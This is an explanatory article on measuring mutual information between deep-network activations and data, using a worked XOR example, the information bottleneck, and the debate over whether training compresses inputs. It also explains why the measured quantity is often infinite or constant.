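# Mutual information between network nodes and data as a way of analysing deep networks

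## Mutual information between activations and data, with a worked example

Mutual information is a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers use it to quantify how the inside of a deep neural network relates to the data. They measure the mutual information between some internal part of the network and the input, the correct answer, or both.

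A deep network is a calculation arranged in layers of nodes (also called units or neurons). For every input, each node produces a single number, its activation. In the simplest design, a node multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a prediction. The layers between the two are called hidden layers. Training runs many examples with known labels through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the labels. After training, the weights are fixed, and an ordinary network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations.

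Below, X is the network's input, Y is the correct label, and T is the activations of one hidden layer taken together.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value. For a variable with finitely many values it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all the values. Logarithms to base 2 make the unit the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, two fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, offers a handy way to read the number: it is roughly the smallest count of yes-or-no questions that will pin down the exact value.

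Now suppose somebody already has the value of Y. The uncertainty about X that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), and mutual information is the difference that Y made:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

An equivalent formula is I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x,y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y. It compares these joint probabilities with the ones that would hold if X and Y were independent. Mutual information is symmetric, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and cannot exceed the smaller of their two entropies. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also captures nonlinear relationships.

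A trained network is a fixed function, so the randomness needed to define mutual information comes from the data. When we draw an example at random and run it through the network, every activation becomes a random variable whose distribution depends on the weights and on the collection of examples.

For a deterministic network this has a simple consequence. The input fixes the activations completely, so no uncertainty about T remains once X is known: H(T|X) = 0. It follows that

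I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

How much a layer carries about its input is therefore the same number as how varied the layer's states are across the data.

### One node or a whole layer

People use the measure in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

One way to measure mutual information between activations and data is to treat a single node's activation as the random variable. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this with trained image classifiers in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They ran held-out labelled images through each network and reduced each activation to one bit, recording whether it exceeded a threshold. Finer quantization made no significant difference. They then counted how often each bit value occurred with each label, and used the counts to estimate each node's entropy and its mutual information with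 the label. Entropy alone would be a poor guide to a node's usefulness, because a node can vary a lot in response to image features unrelated to the classes. Mutual information with the label excludes that variation.

The other way is to treat the whole layer as one variable, whose value is the full list of activations. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) did this in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, where they reduced each layer to two numbers, I(X;T) and I(T;Y). They argued that interpreting any single neuron is "practically meaningless" because a great many different settings of the weights perform about equally well.

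Both uses are still current, sometimes in the same study. In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026) measured mutual information in image classifiers both layer by layer and channel by channel. A channel is a group of nodes that apply the same filter at every position in the image. They found that training concentrates the information about the label in a small share of a layer's channels, which they would have missed by measuring only whole layers.

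### A network small enough to work out by hand

A network receives two input bits, X1 and X2, each set by a fair coin toss. The label is X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A hidden layer with two nodes is enough to compute this label. Node A is X1 AND NOT X2, and node B is X2 AND NOT X1. With the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, A is max(0, X1 − X2) and B is max(0, X2 − X1). The output node adds A and B.

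| X1 | X2 | A | B | Output = Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so H(X) = 2 bits. The hidden layer T = (A, B) has only three states, because the first and last rows both produce (0, 0). That state occurs half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time:

I(X;T) = H(T) = ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits.

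The missing half bit is the difference between 00 and 11, which the layer merges. But each of the three states occurs with only one label, so the layer keeps all the information about the label, and I(T;Y) = H(Y) = 1 bit.

Node A by itself equals 1 in a single row out of four. Its entropy, and so its information about the input, is ¼ · 2 + ¾ · 0.415 = 0.811 bits. For the label, split the cases. When Y = 0, A is always 0 and there is no uncertainty about it. When Y = 1, A is 0 or 1 with equal chance, which is a full bit. On average H(A|Y) = 0.5, and so

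I(A;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

If A = 1, the label Y is certain to be 1, while A = 0 only lowers the chance of Y = 1 from one half to one third. Node B has the same values by symmetry.

The values of the nodes do not add up to the value of the layer. For the label, 0.311 + 0.311 = 0.623 bits, which is less than the layer's 1 bit; the remaining 0.377 bits are available only from A and B together. For the input, 0.811 + 0.811 = 1.623 bits, which is more than the layer's 1.5, because the nodes overlap (if A is 1, B must be 0). Amjad and colleagues suggest reconciling the single-node and whole-layer pictures with partial information decomposition, which splits mutual information into unique, redundant and synergistic shares.

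### Two properties that recommended the measure

The case for using mutual information to analyse layers goes back to Tishby and Zaslavsky's *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015). Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby said that the rationale rested on two properties of mutual information, the data processing inequality and invariance under invertible maps. The 2015 paper argues from the inequality, but only the 2017 paper spells out the invariance.

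The data processing inequality says that processing cannot create information. Suppose three variables form a chain, U → V → W, in which W depends on U only through V. Then I(U;V) ≥ I(U;W). A plain layered network is a chain of this kind. The label affects the layers only by way of the input, and each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it: Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → output. Writing Ŷ for the output, the inequality gives two descending series:

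I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

It also follows that I(X;T) ≥ I(T;Y) for every layer, as Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. A layer cannot carry more information about the label than about the input. This argument depends on the chain. Many modern networks have residual connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, and Alomrani (2021) points out in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* that these connections break the chain.

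Tishby and Zaslavsky liked the inequality because it let them assess every hidden layer. Later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer drops, so I(T;Y) at any layer is an upper bound on its value at all the layers after it. Mutual information can score every layer, whereas an ordinary measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and label, can score only the output, because there are no known correct activations for a hidden layer.

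In the XOR network the two series look like this, with the best single node's information about the label alongside:

| | Information about X | Information about Y | One node's information about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (X1, X2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden layer (A, B) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.311 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values in the last column increase from X1 to A to the output node. X1 alone doesn't help predict the label, because X2 flips the answer half the time. A helps somewhat, and the output node matches the label exactly. This increase doesn't violate the inequality, because A is computed from both input bits and X1 is only one of them. Amjad and colleagues found the same increase in real networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where nodes in the deeper layer carried more information about the label than nodes in the shallower one. They interpret this as a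 shift from information carried jointly to information carried by individual nodes, with more redundancy among the deeper nodes. Information about the label can therefore increase with depth in individual nodes, but not in whole layers of a plain chain.

A similar caution applies to Issitt and colleagues, who report that label information grows with depth even at the level of layers, including in VGG-16, which has no residual connections. They averaged each channel over the image before measuring. One layer's averages do not determine the next layer's, so the inequality does not limit how the measured information changes with depth.

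Relabelling variables with invertible functions leaves their mutual information unchanged, so I(X;Y) = I(ψ(X);φ(Y)) for any invertible ψ and φ. For example, we can replace the hidden nodes A and B with C = A OR B and D = A. The three states (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) become (0,0), (1,1) and (1,0), so A and B can be recovered from C and D. The layer still has 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label, but the label information is distributed differently across the nodes. C alone carries the full bit, whereas A and B each carried 0.311 bits.

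Two networks that start training from different random weights usually end up with different nodes, so they cannot be matched node by node. A layer's two numbers do not depend on these differences, so one can use them to compare networks, even those of quite different design.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge a drawback of this invariance: randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so it can't show whether the rule connecting input and label is simple or close to random. The XOR label has 1 bit of mutual information with the input, but so would the label Y = X1, which needs no hidden layer. They address this by adding a little noise, so that the input determines only the label's probability. How sharply that probability changes from one input to another then reflects the shape of the rule.

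### The information bottleneck and the information plane

Neither number is much use without some idea of what a good value would be. That standard came from an older paper on a problem unrelated to deep networks. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal while keeping the part that matters. Rate-distortion theory, the existing account of lossy compression, requires someone to specify in advance how bad each possible distortion is, which hardly anyone could do for something like speech. They proposed using a second variable to determine which features of the signal are relevant. For speech, this variable could be the transcript if the goal is to recognise words, or the speaker's identity if the goal is to recognise speakers.

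The signal is X, the variable that decides relevance is Y, and the compressed version is T. The method looks for the rule p(t|x), possibly a random one, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes the bits T keeps about the signal X, and the second rewards the bits it keeps about the relevant variable Y. The parameter β sets how many extra bits about X are acceptable for one more bit about Y. At β = 0 the second term vanishes, and the best T is a constant, which carries no information about Y. As β grows, keeping more detail becomes worthwhile. The best solutions over all values of β trace the information curve, which gives the highest I(T;Y) that any representation can reach for each I(X;T). Its slope at any point is 1/β.

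In the XOR network, a constant T scores 0 on this trade-off, where lower is better, and a T equal to the label scores 1 − β. The hidden layer scores 1.5 − β and a copy of the input scores 2 − β, so both score worse than the label at every β. The constant has the lowest score when β is below 1, and the label does when β is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie, along with a whole family of noisy copies of the label. Changing β therefore switches the optimum from one extreme to the other instead of moving it gradually along the curve. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby show that, in general, β picks out a single point on the curve only if the input does not completely determine the label, and they restricted their analysis to such cases.

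When β is greater than 1, the optimal T in this example is a minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest function of X that keeps all the information X has about Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks should ideally learn something close to it. In the 1999 bottleneck method, the user chose T to minimise the expression, whereas an ordinary network is trained to minimise prediction error, with no term for I(X;T). The idea that training still brings the network close to the bottleneck optimum is a hypothesis that has to be tested by measurement.

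The information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical, with one point for each layer. In the XOR network the input is at (2, 1), the hidden layer at (1.5, 1) and the output at (1, 1), so the path from input to output runs straight left, with I(T;Y) staying at its maximum, since I(X;Y) = 1. The hidden layer is half a bit to the right of the optimum because it still separates 01 from 10, which have the same label. During training, a layer's point moves up as the layer gains information about the label and left as it loses information about the input. If the starting weights made A and B zero for every input, the hidden layer would begin at (0, 0) and have to move both up and right. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted such paths for small networks in 2017 and based a general theory of training on them. As Geiger stresses, such plots show estimates of the two quantities,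 which may not behave like the quantities themselves.

### What carries information, and what does what

Mutual information between activations and data measures how much information the activations of a given node or layer carry about the input and about the label. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, contrast this with the question of "what does what" inside the network, which concerns its connections and the effects that its parts have on one another through them.

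In the XOR network, a node's mutual information with the label can change while its effect on the output stays the same. Suppose the weights stay fixed but the data change so that X2 is always 0. A then equals the label and carries a full bit about it, while B is always zero and carries no information. If X1 and X2 always match instead, neither node carries any information. Each node's effect on the output is the same in all these cases; for example, raising A by one always raises the output by one. Marrow and colleagues argue that how well a network generalises has to depend on its wiring, since the wiring fixes the response to inputs that nobody has yet thought of. They therefore propose effective information, a measure that replaces the data with random states imposed on a layer.

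The gap also appears when the data is held fixed. Suppose a third hidden node duplicates A and connects to the output with a weight of zero. It carries 0.811 bits about the input and 0.311 bits about the label, as A does, but the output does not depend on it.

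## The claim that networks first fit their labels and then compress their inputs

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the layers of small networks in the information plane during training and reported two phases. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of passes after that, the estimate of I(X;T) fell. They interpreted this fall as a loss of irrelevant detail and based a theory on it of why deep networks work on examples they have never seen. Before the end of the year, a group at Harvard and the Santa Fe Institute reran the original code and rejected most of the theory.

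### A task small enough to count

Each input in the 2017 experiment is a string of 12 bits, which stand for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. That makes 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely, so H(X) = 12 bits. The label ignores rotation. The inputs fall into 64 groups whose members turn into one another when the sphere rotates, and all the members of a group have the same odds for the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed a score f(x) that rotation leaves unchanged, and turned it into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

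p(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ))).

They set θ so that the two labels were about equally common, and made the steepness γ large enough that the input almost determined the label, with I(X;Y) ≈ 0.99 bits. In principle, a layer could keep only the input's group, which takes at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits to record, and lose no information about the label.

The networks had up to seven hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 nodes (the caption of the main plot gives slightly different widths). The activation function was tanh, another S-shaped curve, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small random batch of examples. It included no explicit regularisation (an added penalty that favours simpler networks).

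To estimate mutual information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin number, so a layer's state became a short list of whole numbers. They ran all 4,096 inputs through the network and counted how often each list occurred with each input and each label. The count covers every possible input, so there is no sampling error, and the only approximation is the binning. Because each layer is deterministic, the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the layer's binned states. The estimate is 12 bits if every input has its own list, and it drops when inputs that had different lists come to share one.

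They trained 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and a random 85% of the inputs. Before training, information about the label, I(T;Y), fell sharply with depth. Over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training examples), it rose in the deeper layers. From then until about 10,000 epochs, the estimated information about the input, I(X;T), fell, while I(T;Y) mostly kept rising. The 50 networks followed such similar paths that averaging them seemed justified.

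When Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5% of the inputs, the fitting phase looked much the same, but during the compression phase the layers lost a good deal of label information along with the input information. They measured I(T;Y) over all 4,096 inputs, including those left out of training, so this loss amounts to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. They attributed the overfitting largely to the compression.

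To see whether the pattern was general, they repeated the analysis on a committee machine, a standard test problem without the spherical symmetry, and found the same two phases. On MNIST they checked only the statistics of the weight updates and did not plot the information plane, which they thought would need better estimators.

### From drift to diffusion

Their paper makes four claims that need different evidence: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase; that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression; that compression is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting; and that the trained layers end up on or very near the information curve, which marks the best trade-off any representation can reach.

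Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed a mechanism for the second claim. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities. It varies between steps because each step uses a different random batch of data, and they compared its mean with its spread.

1. Early in training the batches agree. The mean gradient is much larger than the spread, the weights drift steadily towards lower error, and I(T;Y) rises.
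2. Once the training error is small, the mean gradient is close to zero and the differences between batches dominate. The weights now wander almost at random, or diffuse, except that they cannot wander anywhere that raises the training error much.
3. A random walk of this sort settles in the long run into the most spread-out distribution that the constraint allows. Here that is the distribution over weights with the highest entropy for the given training error.
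4. Weights drawn from this distribution also maximise H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input.
5. H(X) never changes, so I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) falls to its minimum.

The timing fitted, since the switch from drift to diffusion came at around 350 epochs, when the layers' paths across the plane bend to the left. But they only asserted that widely spread weights lead to uncertain inputs, and left the rigorous analysis to other work.

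They used the same picture to explain why depth helps. Under simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so the time needed to lose information grows exponentially with the amount lost. If losing one unit takes e steps, losing six units at once takes e⁶, or about 403, while three layers that lose two units each take 3e², or about 22. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still had poor information about the labels after 10,000 epochs, whereas the output of a network with six hidden layers had all the label information within 400.

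For the claim about the information curve they had a direct test. The bottleneck method gives an equation that the best representations satisfy,

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In words, an input should mostly go to layer states whose label odds resemble its own, and β sets how strictly. For each trained layer they found the β at which the equation best matched the layer's actual behaviour. The five layers they tested lay very close to the curve, the slope of the curve at each point agreed with the fitted β, and β shrank with depth.

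The claim about overfitting had the weakest support. Networks with no explicit regularisation compressed their inputs and also generalised (performed well on new inputs). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that they "believe" the compression was largely responsible for the generalisation.

### Compression in a single node

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code, then changed the activation function from tanh to ReLU and trained again. Because a ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest activation reached during training into 100 equal bins. The estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, which still had sigmoid nodes, compressed. The tanh and ReLU networks both generalised well.

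They explained the difference using a model with one hidden node. The input X is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the node computes h = tanh(wX) for some weight w, and T is the bin that h lands in. As before, I(X;T) = H(T), and the probability of each bin can be calculated exactly from the normal distribution.

Four bins in place of their thirty are enough to show what happens. Put the borders at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. An input lands in one of the two outer bins when it is further from zero than 0.549/w, and the entropy of the four bins comes out as follows:

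| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two outer bins | Binned estimate of I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 1.00 bit |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.84 bits |
| 0.81 | 50% | 2.00 bits |
| 5 | 91% | 1.43 bits |
| 50 | 99% | 1.07 bits |

As the weight grows, the node's outputs first spread out over the bins and then pile up at the two ends, where tanh is nearly flat. The node is then saturated, and its bin shows little more than the sign of the input. With 30 bins the estimate rises higher before it falls, but it approaches the same 1 bit. So the estimate of I(X;T) can rise and then fall for a single node whose weight grows steadily, even with no randomness in its training and no irrelevant detail to discard.

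The fall also comes entirely from the binning. Because tanh is strictly increasing, the unrounded value of h determines X exactly at every weight in the table. For a ReLU node, the binned estimate keeps rising as the weight grows. The node sends the negative half of the inputs to zero, so they all share one bin, while the positive half spreads over more and more bins of fixed width.

A trained network may not behave like a single node, so Saxe and colleagues plotted the activations during training. In the tanh network, activations in the last three hidden layers ended up concentrated in the top and bottom bins. This is generally to be expected, because tanh is almost linear near zero. A network with small weights can therefore compute only an approximately linear function, and its weights have to grow before it can compute a more nonlinear one. Saturation also offers another explanation for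 the slow second phase, because saturated nodes barely respond to changes in their weights and the gradients shrink.

The estimate also depends on where the bins are placed. Spacing the bin borders evenly in the sum that enters tanh, rather than in the activation that comes out, made the bins much finer near −1 and 1, and the compression disappeared from most layers of the same network. The network does not use the bins when it operates, and nothing about it gives a reason to prefer either spacing.

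They also tested other activation functions. Softsign, which flattens at both ends but more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared on MNIST in networks with a first hidden layer of 1,024 nodes, though they trained only one network of each kind for this test.

### Generalisation without compression

A layer can also lose information without saturating. Its nodes might become near-copies of one another, or its weights might cancel some combinations of the inputs. A model with one node and one input can show neither effect. Saxe and colleagues looked for these effects in linear networks, whose nodes output their weighted sums unchanged. Such networks can compute only linear functions, but adding layers still makes their training complicated. Their advantage is that one can calculate both generalisation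 and mutual information without binning.

The set-up has a teacher and a student. The teacher is a fixed linear rule with random weights W₀, which produces the correct outputs as Y = W₀X plus some unpredictable noise of variance σₒ². The student is a linear network with one or more hidden layers that learns from the teacher's examples. Multiplying the student's weight matrices together gives a single matrix W, and its expected error on new examples is exactly

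‖W₀ − W‖² + σₒ²,

the squared distance between the two rules plus the part that nobody could predict. For mutual information they had to assume that a little Gaussian noise blurs the hidden activations, since otherwise the answer is infinite. For one node with weight w, a standard normal input and assumed noise of variance σ², the formula is ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²), which rises as the weight grows.

One such student, with 100 inputs and 100 hidden nodes, learned to generalise well, and its I(X;T) under the noise assumption never fell. Another, with as many training examples as inputs, overfitted substantially, and its I(X;T) never fell either. They then returned to tanh and the original task but trained on 30% of the inputs, which produced modest overfitting alongside plenty of compression. Together with the earlier runs, this fills every combination:

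| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of I(X;T) fell late in training | tanh, original task | tanh, 30% of the inputs |
| No such fall | ReLU, original task; linear student | linear student, as many examples as inputs |

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own runs with 5% of the inputs belong in the top right cell, so the strong form of their claim is hard to defend even on their own evidence. A fall in this estimate is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The two may still tend to occur together, since only a handful of small networks have been tested here, and later work has looked for such a tendency in networks where the mutual information is finite. Saxe and colleagues noted that their linear results come from a task in which every input varies equally and matters about equally to the output. In real data the inputs that vary most may also matter most,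 and they had not examined that case.

### Training without randomness

Saxe and colleagues tested whether compression depends on random batches by training tanh and ReLU networks both with stochastic gradient descent on single randomly chosen examples and with the gradient of the total error over the whole training set. The second method, full-batch training, involves no randomness after the starting weights are chosen, so it has no noise to make the weights diffuse. The tanh networks compressed strongly under both methods, and the ReLU networks compressed under neither.

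This experiment is harder to dispute than the comparison of activation functions because it concerns the same compression in the same kind of tanh network that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied. Objections to the treatment of ReLU therefore do not apply to it.

They also found a gap in the reasoning. The entropy that diffusion is supposed to maximise measures how much the final weights differ between training runs, whereas H(X|T) measures the uncertainty about the input in a single network with fixed weights. Even if a thousand runs ended with very different weights, every one of those networks could still send all 4,096 inputs to different activations.

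Training does switch from drift to diffusion, however. Saxe and colleagues measured the ratio of the mean gradient to its spread and found that it dropped during training in every kind of network they tried, including the ReLU and linear ones that never compressed. Statisticians had long before described the two stages as a search followed by a convergence. A linear network with one hidden node is enough to show why they occur. The weights start small, and training on nearly any example would increase them, so the mean gradient is large. Near the point of lowest error, the increases from some examples cancel the decreases from others, so the mean gradient goes to zero while the individual gradients do not.

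That finding especially weakens the 2017 argument that larger networks compress. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the gradients switch to diffusion on MNIST and took this as sufficient for compression there. But the ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues trained on MNIST made the same switch without compressing in its hidden layers.

### Inputs that the task does not need

These results do not address one intuition in favour of compression. If some inputs are pure noise, a network that generalises well has to ignore them, and ignoring an input seems to mean losing information about it.

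Saxe and colleagues built a task of this kind by giving the linear teacher 100 inputs and setting its weights on 70 of them to zero, so that the predictable part of the output depended only on the other 30. As the student trained, they calculated the hidden layer's information about the whole input and about each of the two groups, again with assumed noise. Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. Total information about the input showed no compression phase because the gain outweighed the loss.

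The student compressed the irrelevant part of the input while it was still fitting the relevant part, so I(X;T) alone would not have revealed the compression. This result fits much of the original intuition, but without a separate second phase. It also suggests that a single number for the whole input is a poor way to study compression, at least when researchers can specify in advance which parts of the input matter, which is rarely possible with photographs.

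### The argument in public review

Saxe and colleagues submitted their paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations, which reviews papers publicly on the website OpenReview. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied there that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and objected in particular to the binning of the ReLU activations.

The reply had some merit. A tanh node's output lies between −1 and 1, but a ReLU node's output has no upper limit, and dividing the range up to the largest activation seen in training is only one of many ways to set the bins. The critics' own experiment also showed that binning can matter, but it did so on a tanh network, where spacing the bins differently erased the compression that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported. If the choice of bins can decide the result, that casts as much doubt on the 2017 plots as on the 2018 ones.

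The critics responded in part by repeating the original task with two other estimators. One was a kernel density method, which treats each activation as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud, and the other was a nearest-neighbour method, which infers entropy from the distances between activations. Both again showed compression in tanh layers and none in ReLU layers, although the kernel method showed less compression than binning did.

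Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) gave the more basic answer in the journal version of the paper, which kept the title. They separated two questions that the exchange had mixed up: which noise or bins to assume, and how accurately to compute mutual information under that assumption. They had computed it exactly for the linear networks and still found no compression, so a poor estimator could not be to blame. Better estimators could not settle the matter for the ordinary networks in dispute either, because I(X;T) is generally infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs and activations, and any finite value depends on an assumption about noise or rounding.

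The critics' wording changed between versions. A November 2017 blog post that summarised the anonymous submission and shares its title, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), quotes the conclusion that the findings "complicate" the theory. In the accepted version, the findings "put in doubt" its generality as an explanation of generalisation. The claim about ReLU layers became weaker, from "do not compress in general" in 2018 to "do not always compress" in 2019. In the journal version, the critics also allowed that the binned estimate might be a useful predictor of generalisation even if it does not faithfully measure mutual information. The theory's proponents changed their position less. In March 2018, the abstract of an invited physics talk, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, still attributed the optimality of deep networks to their noisy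 gradients.

The dispute about estimation matters most for the claim that training has two phases. Binned estimates do show both phases in small tanh networks, and the critics reproduced this with the original code. The broader claim about deep networks in general depended on the bins and the activation function. Estimation had little to do with the failure of the claim that random gradients cause the compression, since tanh networks also compressed without them. The claim about generalisation depends partly on estimation. One can contest the finding that ReLU networks generalise without compressing by contesting the estimate, but this is harder for the tanh networks that compressed and overfitted, because they had the original activation function, task and bins.

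Neither side retested the claim that trained layers lie near the information curve. Saxe and colleagues noted that their linear networks would have allowed an exact comparison, but they did not make it. *Caveats for information bottleneck* (2018) raises a different problem. It shows that when the input completely determines the label, there is no strict trade-off between compression and prediction, and that this is still approximately true when the input nearly determines the label.

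The 2017 task is of the second kind, with 0.99 bits of label information out of a possible 1. A one-bit layer that recorded only the likelier label for each input would carry at least 0.95 bits about Y. The information curve therefore reaches almost its full height at I(X;T) = 1 bit and is nearly flat from there to 12 bits. Any layer that keeps nearly all the label information will plot close to the curve, however much else it carries about the input, so closeness to the curve is weak evidence of efficient compression. The match between the layers and the bottleneck equation is a stricter test, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed it from the same binned activations.

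## Why the quantity is often infinite or constant, and what estimators measure instead

In most deterministic networks, a short argument gives the true value of I(X;T), so it doesn't need to be estimated. The value is usually infinite for continuous inputs, while for a finite dataset it usually equals the logarithm of the number of examples throughout training. The rises and falls in published information planes therefore come from the estimators, which mostly measure how the activations are arranged in space.

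### Continuous inputs: an infinite value

If an input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and a node copies it, dividing the range into two equal bins gives an estimate of 1 bit, four bins give 2 bits, and 1,024 bins give 10 bits. For continuous variables, mutual information is the limit of such estimates as the bins shrink. Here the estimates grow without limit, so the mutual information is infinite. It is also infinite if the node applies tanh instead of copying, because tanh never makes two different values equal.

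Saxe and colleagues had made this point for layers whose activations have a continuous distribution. Many layers don't qualify. If a layer of 20 nodes receives only three inputs, its activations lie on a three-dimensional sheet inside a 20-dimensional space, and no ordinary density describes them there. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a theorem that covers such layers too. It has two assumptions:

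- At least part of the input's distribution has a density, which is continuous on some closed and bounded region.
- The activation function either has a continuous and strictly positive slope everywhere, or is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes every distance by a factor between two fixed positive limits.

Under these assumptions, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions are special cases, such as weights that are all zero, which a random draw has no chance of producing. Tanh, the sigmoid and softplus meet the slope condition. The leaky ReLU, which gives negative sums a small slope instead of setting them to zero, is bi-Lipschitz.

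The ordinary ReLU meets neither condition, because it is constant for all negative sums. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which two ReLU nodes form a step. The function max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − b) is 0 up to a, rises to b, and stays there. If the inputs come in separate clumps and none falls on the slope, the output takes only two values and carries at most 1 bit. Shifting the step so that its slope crosses a clump makes the mutual information infinite. The theorem therefore does not rule out finite values in ReLU networks, but a small change of weights can make them infinite.

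One can also object to the assumption of continuous inputs, because a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels holds at most 6,272 bits. Geiger considers a continuous model appropriate for data with so many dimensions. If the inputs are treated as discrete instead, any layer that keeps different images distinct has I(X;T) = H(X), which is still a constant, though an unknown one.

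In classification, the information about the label, I(T;Y), is finite because it can't exceed H(Y), and researchers can at least in principle estimate it from enough data.

### A finite dataset: a constant value

In practice researchers rarely know the distribution of the inputs, so they use the dataset in its place and give each of its n examples a probability of 1/n. If no example appears twice, H(X) = log₂ n. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain what follows. With a strictly increasing activation function and almost any weights, n different inputs produce n different layer states. This holds even when a layer is narrower than the one before it, because finitely many points almost never land on top of one another when they are projected onto fewer dimensions. The layer therefore has

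I(X;T) = H(T) = log₂ n.

For the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task, this is 12 bits in every tanh layer at every epoch. By the same argument, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Even before training, a layer with random weights has all the label information in the input, possibly in the far decimal places of its activations. The true quantities therefore show neither fitting nor compression in such a network.

The argument fails when the layer merges examples. A ReLU layer can do this, as the XOR network's hidden layer does with 00 and 11. Finite precision can also cause merging. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that activations near saturation often became identical even as 64-bit numbers. However, a layer merges two inputs only if every node has the same activation for both.

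When examples merge, I(X;T) changes in jumps. If two of 4,096 examples come to share a state that no other example has, I(X;T) falls by 2/4,096, or about 0.0005 bits. Between jumps it stays constant, however much the weights change. Amjad and Geiger raised this as an obstacle to training, since the slope of the bottleneck expression is zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no direction in which to update the weights.

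The same degeneracy makes mutual information between layers a poor measure of whether two networks compute their answers in similar ways. For example, suppose two tanh networks are trained on the same 32 inputs, one to output the first bit of the input and the other to output random labels. If both keep the inputs distinct, each layer has 5 bits of entropy and shares all 5 with every layer of the other network. The layers therefore match perfectly by this measure, even though one network has learned a simple rule and the other has memorised a list. Researchers can get other values by treating nearly equal activations as equal, but which layers match then depends on the tolerance they choose.

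### What binning, added noise and kernel density compute

Every finite, changing value in an information plane for such a network comes from a loss of precision that the researcher introduced. The binning estimate of I(X;T), as in the 2017 experiments, is the entropy of the layer's binned states. To estimate I(T;Y), researchers calculate this entropy separately for the inputs with each label and subtract the weighted average from the entropy for all inputs.

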